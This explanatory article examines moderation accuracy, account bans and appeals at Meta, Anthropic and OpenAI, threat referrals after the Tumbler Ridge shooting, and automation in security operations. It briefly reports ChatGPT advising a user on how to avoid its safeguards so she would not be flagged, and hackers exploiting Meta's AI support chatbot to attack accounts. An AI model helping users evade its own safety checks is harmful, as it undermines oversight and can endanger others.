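Precision does not measure the violations that a platform leaves up. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue that platforms should report both precision and recall, because a single summary figure can hide whether they remove too much or too little. To find missed violations with less effort than random sampling requires, Wei and colleagues use a classifier to divide posts into groups and sample each group separately.

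User reports can set an upper limit on recall, much as appeals do for precision. If a platform removes a post only after someone reports it, the platform has usually confirmed that it missed a violation. In one example from Agarwal and colleagues, a platform removes 1 million posts and confirms 140,000 misses. Even if every removal is correct, its recall is at most 1,000,000 ÷ 1,140,000, or 87.7%. This limit holds only if the million includes every violating post the platform removed in that category, by whatever route.

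The two methods can be combined to raise an alarm when reversals exceed the audit's upper limit for errors, but such an alarm indicates a problem with the figures and is not in itself evidence of poor moderation. Suppose an audit puts the maximum at 20,000 errors but the platform has reversed 47,000 removals. At least one figure must be wrong, which is worth investigating. The audit may have drawn a bad sample, for instance, or the reversals may include removals from another period. If moderation gets worse and the audit measures the decline correctly, its upper limit rises too, so the alarm doesn't go off. When both counts are sound and the audit's limit has 95% confidence, the alarm will go off at most 5% of the time, however many mistakes the platform makes.

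### Can outsiders trust the counts?

Anyone calculating a platform's error rate from outside needs to know how many decisions it made, but the published totals often disagree. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compared Instagram's transparency reports with the EU database in which platforms record their individual decisions. Instagram's third report listed 18.0 million account terminations, while the database had 12.6 million for the same period. In the next period the database had more, 23.7 million against 18.5 million. An error rate calculated from one total could therefore differ greatly from one calculated from the other, though the gaps do not show that Instagram closed the wrong accounts.

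Platforms also use different measures of accuracy. Sekwenz and colleagues found that Instagram reported an automation overturn rate of 8.4% and TikTok an "error rate" of 1.4%. The two figures lack a common definition, so they cannot be used to compare the platforms' accuracy.

The EU's common reporting template, which platforms first used for the second half of 2025, has not solved these problems. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the new reports from eight large platforms against 630 million database entries and found problems with data quality at all eight. X sent almost nothing to the database for the first 56 days. Its median delay over the half-year was about 31 days, and TikTok's was nearly 18. An outsider would therefore often learn about removals too late to give the early warning that Agarwal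 and colleagues have in mind.

Even Meta's detailed complaint figures do not meet the conditions for the check. Meta notes that some complaints concern removals counted in earlier reports and that some restored posts relate to earlier complaints. The 3.3% figure for Facebook is therefore not a strict minimum for the error rate of removals in that half-year. To calculate one, Meta would have to match each restored post to its original removal, using records that outsiders cannot see.

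## What has happened as platforms moved review from people to AI?

In March 2026, Meta announced that AI would take over much of the reviewing it had paid outside companies to do. Meta says its new systems make fewer mistakes than people, but it has published too little about its tests for anyone else to check. Outsiders can examine some wrongly banned accounts, several of which Meta restored only after a journalist asked about them. These cases are good evidence that Meta's appeals can fail people who did nothing wrong, but they can't reliably show whether AI makes more mistakes than the reviewers it is replacing.

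### What Meta gave to AI and what it kept

Meta (2026) plans to introduce the new systems over several years while relying less on outside vendors. The systems use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), and the vendors include Accenture, whose moderators review posts by hand.

Meta thinks AI is better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content, and to drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. Its own staff still make the highest-stakes decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

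Meta said in its newsroom post that people would "play a key role" in decisions on these appeals, and on its policy site that expert teams make the final decision. The second statement is stronger, because a company could claim that someone who only designs the appeal software plays a key role. Meta did not promise in either place that a person would check a ban before it takes effect.

Meta also introduced an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram, which typically answers in under five seconds. It can reset a password, explain why Meta removed a post and help the user follow an appeal. An assistant with access to accounts creates a new way to attack them. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts in May 2026.

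### How good are Meta's test results?

Meta says it compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before it lets the AI take over. It announced these early results in March:

| Area | Result |
|---|---|
| Adult sexual solicitation | Twice as many violations found as by review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower |
| Login scams | 5,000 attempts a day that no review team had caught |
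| Impersonation | Over 80% fewer user reports about the most impersonated celebrities |
| Advertising | 7% fewer views of ads with scams and other serious violations |

The result for sexual solicitation would be a large improvement. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. A system that finds twice as many violations and has a 60% lower mistake rate would remove almost twice as many posts (1,875), but fewer by mistake (75).

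But Meta has not disclosed how often the reviewers were wrong. If they were wrong 40% of the time, the AI would still be wrong 16% of the time. Meta also has not published the number of posts tested, their languages, or how it decided which removals were mistakes. The reviewers' training also matters, since GPT-4 did about as well as lightly trained moderators in OpenAI's 2023 comparison but worse than well-trained ones.

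Meta has since given a much less impressive average. Its spokesman Daniel Roberts said in July that the new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a November statement to the Guardian in which Meta repeated these figures. If reviewers wrongly removed 90 posts in every 1,000, a system with a 13% lower mistake rate would still wrongly remove about 78.

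In Meta's regular audits, average precision held steady on Facebook and improved on Instagram between late 2025 and June 2026. These averages combine decisions by people and by software, so it is unclear which of the two improved. They also cover decisions about posts rather than accounts, so Meta could wrongly ban more users without lowering the averages.

Meta credits language models with a fall in nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% of content views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, saying it used the models to close gaps in enforcement. However, Meta had said in March that it was also starting to use AI to measure how common violating content is, and that its next reports would reflect this, so some of the fall could come from the change in measurement.

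### Bans that Meta admitted were wrong

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta notified her that it had flagged the accounts for deletion because they broke its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, but Meta rejected the appeal a week later and told her she could not ask for another review.

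The New York Times then asked Meta about five banned accounts, including Hanson's. According to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology blog, Meta found that it had banned two of the accounts by mistake, that two of the bans resulted from hacking, and that the remaining ban was legitimate. Meta restored Hanson's account and apologised.

Meta said in its defence that its older tools had banned all five. If so, the cases are not evidence against the new systems. But this explains only the original bans, not why Hanson's appeal failed. Either a staff member wrongly rejected her appeal, or Meta had not yet put into practice its promise, made that month, that staff would make the final decision on such appeals.

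The Hansons run their business from Portugal, so the DSA's complaint rules should have covered them. They could also have gone to a dispute body, although platforms rarely send those bodies the evidence in cases about accounts.

Some users have lost their accounts over an accusation of child sexual exploitation. One was Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years. Hackers had seized her accounts. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but according to Constantin, nothing worked until the Times intervened.

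Meta understandably acts quickly on this kind of accusation. It sent more than 2.6 million reports from its apps to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the last quarter of 2025, over 2 million of them about shared photos and videos. At that scale, even a very accurate system would wrongly accuse many people. If 1% of the reports about photos and videos were mistaken, that would be more than 20,000 in three months, though not every report leads to a ban.

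Similar complaints predate the March announcement. Slashdot quotes BBC reporting from 2025 about a woman who lost the Instagram account for her dress shop and got it back after the BBC questioned Meta's press office. Five minutes later, Instagram suspended her personal account.

Human review did not help another user in the BBC's report, at least at first. He spent a month appealing, and the BBC understood that a human moderator had checked his case in June and decided that he had broken a policy. Instagram restored his account at the end of July and told him he had done nothing wrong, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked about him.

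None of this gives an error rate, because journalists choose cases in which the user seems innocent, and many banned users presumably did break the rules. But Meta recognised some of these mistakes quickly once its press office was involved. The information it needed was apparently available, but the ordinary appeal had not brought it to someone who would use it.

### Did a person look at these cases?

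Many banned users believe that no human reviewed their appeals. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals. Constantin writes that Meta handed appeals to AI, a claim that conflicts with Meta's statements about who makes the final decision. The available evidence is usually not enough to tell whether a human reviewed an appeal.

SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post based on reports by CBC News and The Canadian Press, describes the case of Jasmine Ault, a Toronto resident. On 24 September 2026, she found that Meta had closed her Instagram account and her 20-year-old Facebook account. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again. Meta never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken. She could reach only chatbots, which could not resolve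 the problem.

A headline in TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman's 'digital memories'*, apparently about the same case, attributes the closure of the appeal to Meta's AI. That is plausible, since a person could hardly have examined a 20-year-old account in a few minutes. But a person could have glanced at one flagged post and clicked "reject", which would look the same to the user as a rejection by AI.

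In a comment in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026), another user similarly wrote that Meta's decision to ban him in January appeared to be part of a pattern of automated decisions without meaningful human review. But he could not see who, if anyone, had read his appeal.

The evidence is better when Meta itself confirms that software acted. In October 2026, Meta removed accounts belonging to No Kings, a movement against some of President Trump's policies, on a weekend when the movement had planned protests across the United States. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said a spike in the account's "reading" behaviour had triggered an automated action, "clearly taken in error", according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026). If so, the activists' posts did not cause the removal, and reviewing those posts more accurately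 would not have prevented it.

The Oversight Board said the accounts should have been in cross-check, a Meta programme that gives certain users extra review before Meta acts against them. It thought this would probably have prevented the error. Cross-check would be a reasonable fix for a national protest movement, but not for someone like Ault, who has no public profile to qualify her for it.

A Florida Senate candidate and the campaign of Brazil's President Lula also faced restrictions that autumn. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reports that Meta blamed errors in its systems each time but is automating more anyway. Lula's team claimed that Meta had hidden his profile from searches on purpose. Meta denies political bias, and a wrong decision by software is not evidence of it. Still, "an error in our systems" could mean a classifier's mistake, a badly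 chosen threshold or an ordinary bug, and these need different remedies.

### The Oversight Board's first account ban

On 4 June 2026, the Oversight Board decided its first case about a permanently disabled account. Users cannot currently appeal such bans to the Board, so Meta had to refer the case. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld the ban but criticised almost everything else about the case.

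The Instagram account, which had more than 70,000 followers, published two posts showing a bullseye over a female journalist's face and another accusing her of sexual activity with a public figure. The journalist complained to people she knew at Meta, who passed the complaint to internal teams. Those teams at first removed only the sexual accusation. Meta identified the two threats and banned the account only after another complaint through her contacts. The Board noted that someone without contacts at the company would have had no recourse.

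Moving decisions from software to staff would therefore not have been enough to protect her. The Board thought a lack of specific guidance might explain why Meta missed the threats. It proposed a more detailed framework for reviewers that would still let them consider context.

Meta can permanently ban an account either for a single violation it considers egregious or for reaching a limit on strikes, which expire after a year. This account was close to the limit but had not reached it. Meta banned it because it considered the threats egregious, and cited the account's many other violations as further justification.

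Meta had already restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. Each restriction only stopped the user from broadcasting live, though his violations were in ordinary posts. Instagram has no temporary suspension, so the next penalty after a ban on live video is losing the whole account. The Board suggested making accounts read-only temporarily, which would have stopped this user from posting more abuse and given him a chance to change.

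Meta's rules were also hard to follow. Meta said on one page that a user might be blocked from creating content for 30 days after five strikes, and on another that it took ten.

The Board received more than 750 comments that met its terms for submission, largely from users who did not understand their bans or thought them wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said Meta had banned them after strangers took over their accounts, or had rejected their appeals within moments. Some had opened new accounts to buy Meta Verified, which offers round-the-clock support, and said Meta then banned those accounts for evading the original ban.

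The Board called the reports of instant rejections anecdotal. People with a grievance are much more likely than others to comment, so 750 comments are weak evidence of how common wrongful bans are. But the Board had heard the same complaints since 2020, and it did not need to know the error rate to find fault with the appeal process.

The Board's main criticism was that an appeal does little good if the company reruns the same automated process on the same inputs. It wanted users to be able to explain themselves in writing, and companies to prioritize human review in borderline cases. It considered this especially important for bans after a single violation, where one wrong classification can make someone lose the whole account. It also wanted companies to tell users what part automation played in a ban, since Ault and many commenters could only guess.

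These principles were for the whole industry. The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, though it expects to make some in later account cases. Meta has to respond publicly to formal recommendations, so without them it is under less pressure to answer this decision. According to a summary of Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026), published in July, Meta said it would respond in two months. The Board's page for the case lists Meta's implementation of the decision as "upcoming".

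The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced another ban case on 2 December. Meta had disabled an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and a profile picture showing leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation. The account had posted nothing else. Two users reported it, and a human reviewer decided the picture broke the rules. The Board labels the case a user appeal, but Meta referred it, and the account's owner had not appealed.

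People at Meta decided on the ban both in this case and in the journalist's, and neither account holder complained to the Board. The typical commenter describes a different process, in which software bans the account and nobody reads the appeal. The Board will need a case of that kind to find out how often the commenters are right, and it currently depends on Meta to refer one.

### Fewer reviewers, more languages

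Meta cut staff while it introduced the new systems. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes employees who told the Guardian in November 2026 that moderation now ran on "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their people. One employee described trying to raise a problem with certain teams and finding that they no longer existed. Others said it had become harder to reach anyone who could fix a complicated case.

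The employees are unnamed, and they may judge the replacement harshly because their colleagues have lost their jobs. But they can see whether a team still answers, which affects how useful Meta's promise about appeals is. A company can have people make every final decision without giving them enough time to read the file.

TikTok's software already handles most violating content in the EU without a person reviewing it first. In August 2025, the company put several hundred UK moderation jobs at risk and planned to move work to other European offices while relying more on AI.

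Meta's employees also said that the AI struggles with nuance outside English. Meta, by contrast, says its new systems can recognize regional slang and code words, and that they work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. Both accounts could be true, because a system can process a language without judging posts in it well.

Documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked in 2021 show that Facebook's tools for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. Language models have improved a lot since then, so we can't infer from this figure how Meta's systems treat Arabic today. It does show why an average error rate across all languages is not enough.

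Meta's claim of 13% fewer mistakes is such an average. Suppose that nine in ten decisions concern languages the AI handles well, and the rest concern languages it handles badly:

| | Share of decisions | Reviewers' mistake rate | AI's mistake rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-handled languages | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| Badly handled languages | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| All languages | 100% | 10% | 8.7% |

Meta reports that its overall mistake rate fell by 13%. Its systems may have improved in every language, but the average could also have fallen by that much while speakers of languages the systems handle badly faced, hypothetically, 50% more mistakes.

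Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 takedowns of accounts on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times as many per month. The group counts only the cases it learns about, so some of the increase may have come from more people reporting their bans as the subject got more attention.

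Meta could resolve much of this by publishing its test results and account bans by language. The Oversight Board has asked for the ban figures by language. The DSA requires accuracy figures by language, but only for the official languages of the EU, which do not include Arabic.

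## How do AI companies review account bans and threats of violence?

Companies that run chatbots also ban users, often for what they typed in a private conversation. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses software to flag accounts and says trained staff then assess them and report the most dangerous cases to the police. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed. Neither company promises in its appeal instructions that a person will decide the appeal.

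### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year. Successful appeals rose about 25-fold.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of bans appealed | Reversals as share of appeals | Reversals as share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
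| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic does not explain either increase. The share of banned users who appealed barely changed, so the reversal rate did not rise just because more of them appealed. One faulty detector could have banned many harmless accounts that Anthropic later restored. The company may also have started granting appeals more readily or banning people for different reasons.

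Anthropic's stated reasons for banning accounts have widened. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) had added breaches of its terms of service and of its policy on supported countries. But it also used this wider description for the second half of 2025, when it banned only 1.45 million accounts, so the new wording alone cannot explain the jump to 11.4 million. User growth is not an obvious explanation either, because bans fell by more than a third from the 1.1 million that Anthropic (2025) reported for late 2024 before they rose.

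A breakdown by reason would help, because these bans involve different kinds of mistake. A company can get a fact wrong, such as whether someone opened an account from an unsupported country, or misinterpret a conversation, such as one about explosives that was research for a novel. The first kind of mistake is much like being wrong about whether an employee owns the account she is logging in to.

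Anthropic publishes how many appeals it received but not how many it decided, so the 10.6% is also not quite a reversal rate. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that replies are taking longer than normal. If half of the 398,000 appeals were still undecided at the end of June, users would have won about 21% of those decided. As with the platforms, none of these percentages is an error rate, because more than 96% of the banned users never appealed.

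A user appeals by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form. Anthropic says its Safeguards team "can further investigate" the ban, but sets no deadline and does not say who makes the decision. Banned users can usually still export their data, so a wrongful ban is less destructive than losing a 20-year-old Facebook account. However, Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

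*EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic's overview of its moderation in the EU, explains that versions of Claude set up as classifiers detect violations and help enforce the rules in real time. The overview contains no complaint figures and does not describe the role of staff in bans or appeals. Anthropic considers only some features of Claude.ai to be covered by the DSA, so the Act's rule against deciding complaints solely by automated means may not help someone banned over a private chat. Article 22 of the GDPR might help if the person depends on the account for work.

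### What OpenAI says about bans

OpenAI publishes less about its bans. Its *Trust & transparency* covers police requests for data and reports of child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, but has no count of bans or appeals. ChatGPT's search feature alone had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, so even a very low rate of wrongful bans could affect many people.

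In April 2026, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) stated that trained staff review accounts and conversations flagged by its software. They consider the surrounding messages and patterns over time, then dismiss the flag, act on it or escalate it. Six days later, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) said only that its team "may review" flagged content. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the first was about violence and the second covered all violations. But a user banned for something other than violence cannot tell whether a person reviewed the case.

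OpenAI's wording on appeals is also vague. The company said in April that it reviews appeals, and in May that it "may reassess" a decision, taking into account anything the user adds. Users appeal by email or through the support service, so they can at least explain themselves.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. She injured about 25 others, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

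O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and OpenAI sent it to human reviewers to assess whether the user had broken its policies and whether to refer her to law enforcement. OpenAI concluded that she had broken its policies, but it saw no "credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral.

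People, not just software, reviewed the account, and the outcome depended on how they understood the threshold.

The word "planning" could have made a difference, because someone can describe a shooting in detail without mentioning a plan to carry one out. Over several days, Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The Decoder also quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who gave the threshold slightly differently, as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Under that wording, a reviewer could find a risk without any sign of a plan.

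The "imminent" requirement is harder to meet, because the attack came eight months after the ban and few people would call that imminent. The reviewers may therefore have applied the rule correctly and still reached the wrong result, as Meta may have done when it removed the "cowardly bot" comment under its bullying rule. The rule presumably exists to let the police stop attacks. An attack planned for next year can matter as much for that purpose as one planned for next week, and the police would have more time to prevent it.

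### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, so staff can now refer a user who has not mentioned a target, a means or a time if there may still be a risk of imminent violence. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

This fits poorly with the rest of the policy, which still requires an imminent risk. Reviewers must now either read "imminent" broadly or infer urgency from other signs in the conversation. OpenAI has not published the structured criteria its staff use, so outsiders cannot tell which other accounts would qualify.

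Once people know what an account's owner did, it is also easy for them to say they would have referred the account. A better test would be to give reviewers the June 2025 conversations mixed with similar ones from people who never hurt anyone, without telling them which are which. If the reviewers referred her and most of the others too, the new criteria would be doing little to distinguish her from people who never hurt anyone.

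In her letter dated 26 February 2026, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with experts "several months ago", so at least some of the changes probably came before the shooting. She did not say whether OpenAI then rechecked the accounts it had already banned for violence. Doing so might have identified the shooter's account before the shooting.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the authorities released her name. Mother Jones later reported on conversations from the months before the attack. In one, ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid its safeguards so that the system would not flag her, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026). If these conversations took place on the second account, a better referral rule would have helped only if the software had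 also brought them to a reviewer. O'Leary promised better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the software's thresholds.

### Who decided not to call the police?

About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting the police in June 2025. The Decoder reports that management decided against it, while Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) attributes the decision to the group itself. Both rely on the Wall Street Journal. The difference matters because managers overruling trained investigators is a different problem from investigators misjudging a threat.

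In 30 lawsuits filed in September 2026, people present at the shooting claim that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes a denial from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon said that the head of that department had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role. He added that the investigators and the legal department report to him.

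The plaintiffs base their claim about who made the decision on "information and belief", which means they have yet to prove it. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon disputes who made the decision and why, but he does not deny that the investigators recommended a referral.

OpenAI may have to disclose more. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked for details of its policies and of the shooter's interactions with ChatGPT. The commissioner opened an investigation in June when the company did not comply, and in September ordered it to hand over documents. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The province is also suing OpenAI and wants it to release the conversation logs, as *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*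 reports. It is hard to judge how obvious the danger was until someone outside the company can read what the reviewers read in June 2025.

### Two hundred referrals in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not provide an earlier figure for comparison, name the countries involved or give the number of arrests. These referrals are separate from police requests to OpenAI. The company received 75 requests for the content of conversations in the second half of 2025, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, and 146 in the following six months.

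Some referrals clearly concern serious threats. In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted the places she often went and described waiting for her in the car park of a sports facility. OpenAI reviewed the conversation and told the FBI, which alerted the local police. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. His lawyer said he did not own the guns he had claimed to have bought. Because he had named a target, a method and a deadline, his threat would probably have met even OpenAI's old threshold for referral.

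A case in Brazil is less settled. Police arrested a 36-year-old farmer whom they accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the investigators lacked evidence they needed, because the same sentence could be a plan or a reply to a chatbot's suggestion to write a crime story together.

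OpenAI cites the Brazilian case to support its claim that referrals are disrupting violent plots. Rijo notes that the company has promised a community safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing the number of bans or a breakdown of referrals by country. The most useful addition would be what the police found when they followed up on referrals.

OpenAI reportedly suspended the accounts of hundreds of users who asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, but reported none of them to the authorities, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. The law did not require it to report them. Asking for a recipe shows interest, but may be weak evidence that the person intends to hurt anybody.

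### Missed attacks and false reports

Attackers are so rare among the users of a popular chatbot that a lower threshold produces mostly false reports. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and 50 of them plan a serious attack in a given year:

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers reported | 25 | 40 |
| Attackers missed | 25 | 10 |
| Harmless users reported | 500 | 50,000 |
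| Share of reports that are right | 4.8% | 0.08% |

The lower threshold catches 15 more attackers than the higher one, but it also reports another 49,500 people who would never have hurt anyone, even though it wrongly reports only one in 10,000 harmless users. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter suggest that it operates much closer to the higher threshold.

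There is a good argument for referring doubtful cases to the police. Many people would accept 49,500 pointless reports to prevent 15 attacks. The police also have information that a chatbot company lacks, such as whether the person owns a gun or has threatened someone before, and can drop most cases after a short check. But they would have to find 40 real threats among 50,040 reports, and a wrong guess could put an innocent person in a cell or bring armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis. Nobody can undo a police visit, whereas a banned user can appeal and get the account back.

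To protect users from false reports, employees must read conversations that people thought were private, a problem that does not arise with public posts. If reviewers referred one flagged user in a hundred, they would read the chats of about 5 million people to produce those 50,040 reports. OpenAI says it limits what its reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality. Some people would still stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including some who might have taken its advice to get help.

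David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, argued in October 2026 that the law should require companies to report any conversation about causing harm that they become aware of, just as someone who overheard one would call the emergency number. Heidi Tworek, a historian at the University of British Columbia, replied that platforms have no such general duty because of concerns about overreporting and the policing of vulnerable groups, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy complaint puts focus on messaging and social media firms* (2026). Overreporting is a concern because people often say "I'm going to kill them" without meaning it.

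Eby's comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a passer-by hears one conversation and faces no fine for staying silent. A company penalized only for missed threats would have a strong incentive to report anything doubtful. A duty that starts once a company is aware of a threat could also encourage it to look for threats less.

US law already requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, and Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026. Most of them (12,614) came from matching files against a database of known images, which requires almost no interpretation, but no such database exists for threats.

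Still, leaving the threshold to the companies has a drawback. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are those who make money from them. An outside auditor could check whether OpenAI's reviewers are missing threats by reading a sample of the cases closed without a referral. This wouldn't require the company to refer thousands more people to the police.

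OpenAI is also adding steps short of a referral. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. OpenAI plans to tell parents when it pauses a teenager's account. A wrongly ended chat does far less harm than a wrongful arrest, so it makes sense to let software end chats on its own. But parents may react badly to a false alarm, and a parent who learns only that an account is paused has little information to act on.

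### Vetted access for security work

Questions about hacking pose a similar problem, because a defender and an attacker may send exactly the same request, and reading it more carefully won't show which of them sent it. A hospital's security engineer might ask for code that exploits a flaw in the hospital's patient database to check whether a repair worked, while a criminal might want the same code to break in.

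One solution is to vet people and decide in advance whom to trust with riskier help, so the company does not have to guess the purpose of each request. Anthropic's *Safeguards* lists a Cyber Verification Program with its own security requirements, alongside a page on identity verification. Vetting can still lead a company to approve a criminal who works for a real security firm, or to reject a student or a volunteer who maintains free software because they have no employer to vouch for them.

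An unvetted defender whose request is blocked has fewer options than a banned user. Anthropic's appeal instructions cover bans, warnings and paused access for organisations, but do not mention refused requests or rejected applications for verification. Warnings could be a particular problem for security firms that build their tools on Claude, because Anthropic bases them on violations across a customer's whole account. A firm that tests hundreds of clients' systems might look like a persistent attacker. It can contest a warning by email, but an engineer responding to an attack may need an answer within minutes.

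## Where do people fit in AI-assisted security operations?

An engineer responding to an attack often works with a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers and accounts for signs of a break-in. In two field studies of these centres, language models explained evidence or drafted reports, while analysts decided what the evidence meant and what to do. Software is more likely to act alone when an attack has to be contained, because an attacker can do a lot of damage in the half hour a person may take to respond.

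### From alert to containment

Detection software compares logins, commands and network connections with the signatures of known attacks or with a model of normal behaviour. It raises an alert when activity matches a signature or looks unusual. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes how three tiers of analysts divide the work that follows. Tier 1 analysts, who are often junior, sort the alerts (triage) and pass complicated or serious cases to tier 2 for investigation and repair. Tier 3 handles major incidents and searches for attackers that no alert has revealed.

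If the attack is real, the team tries to contain it, for example by isolating a computer from the network or locking an account.

| Step | What software can do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Compare activity with known attacks and normal behaviour, and raise alerts | Write and adjust the detection rules |
| Triage | Gather related records, rank alerts, draft a verdict | Close harmless alerts and pass on the rest |
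| Investigation | Explain unfamiliar commands, search logs | Work out what the attacker did and how far they got |
| Containment | Isolate a computer or lock an account, alone or after approval | Approve the action, or review it and undo it |

Looking something up rarely needs approval, since a bad search only wastes time. Whether containment needs approval depends on the product and its settings. Microsoft, for example, offers both full and semi-automation. Approval matters most for irreversible actions, such as wiping a computer, because a later review couldn't undo them.

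The number of alerts is the main reason to automate triage. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) cites an estimate that a typical large company's security operations centre receives over 17,000 alerts a week, more than half of them false. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take about 2,830 hours, or a full week's work for 71 analysts. Even if AI halved the time per alert, the centre would still need about 35 analysts. Most centres therefore have to let software close some alerts or leave some unread.

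People also respond less to a warning the more often they have seen it turn out to be harmless, which psychologists call habituation. An analyst who has closed the same alert 200 times may barely read it the next time. This is part of what security teams call alert fatigue. A new detection rule that mostly produces false alarms can therefore make a centre less safe.

### One incident under two designs

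Suppose a hospital's software raises two alerts at 2 a.m. Someone has logged in to a payroll clerk's account from an unfamiliar computer, and that computer is changing large numbers of files on the server that holds patients' medication records. The cause could be ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand money to unlock them, or a contractor who is moving the records to a new system using an account he should not have borrowed.

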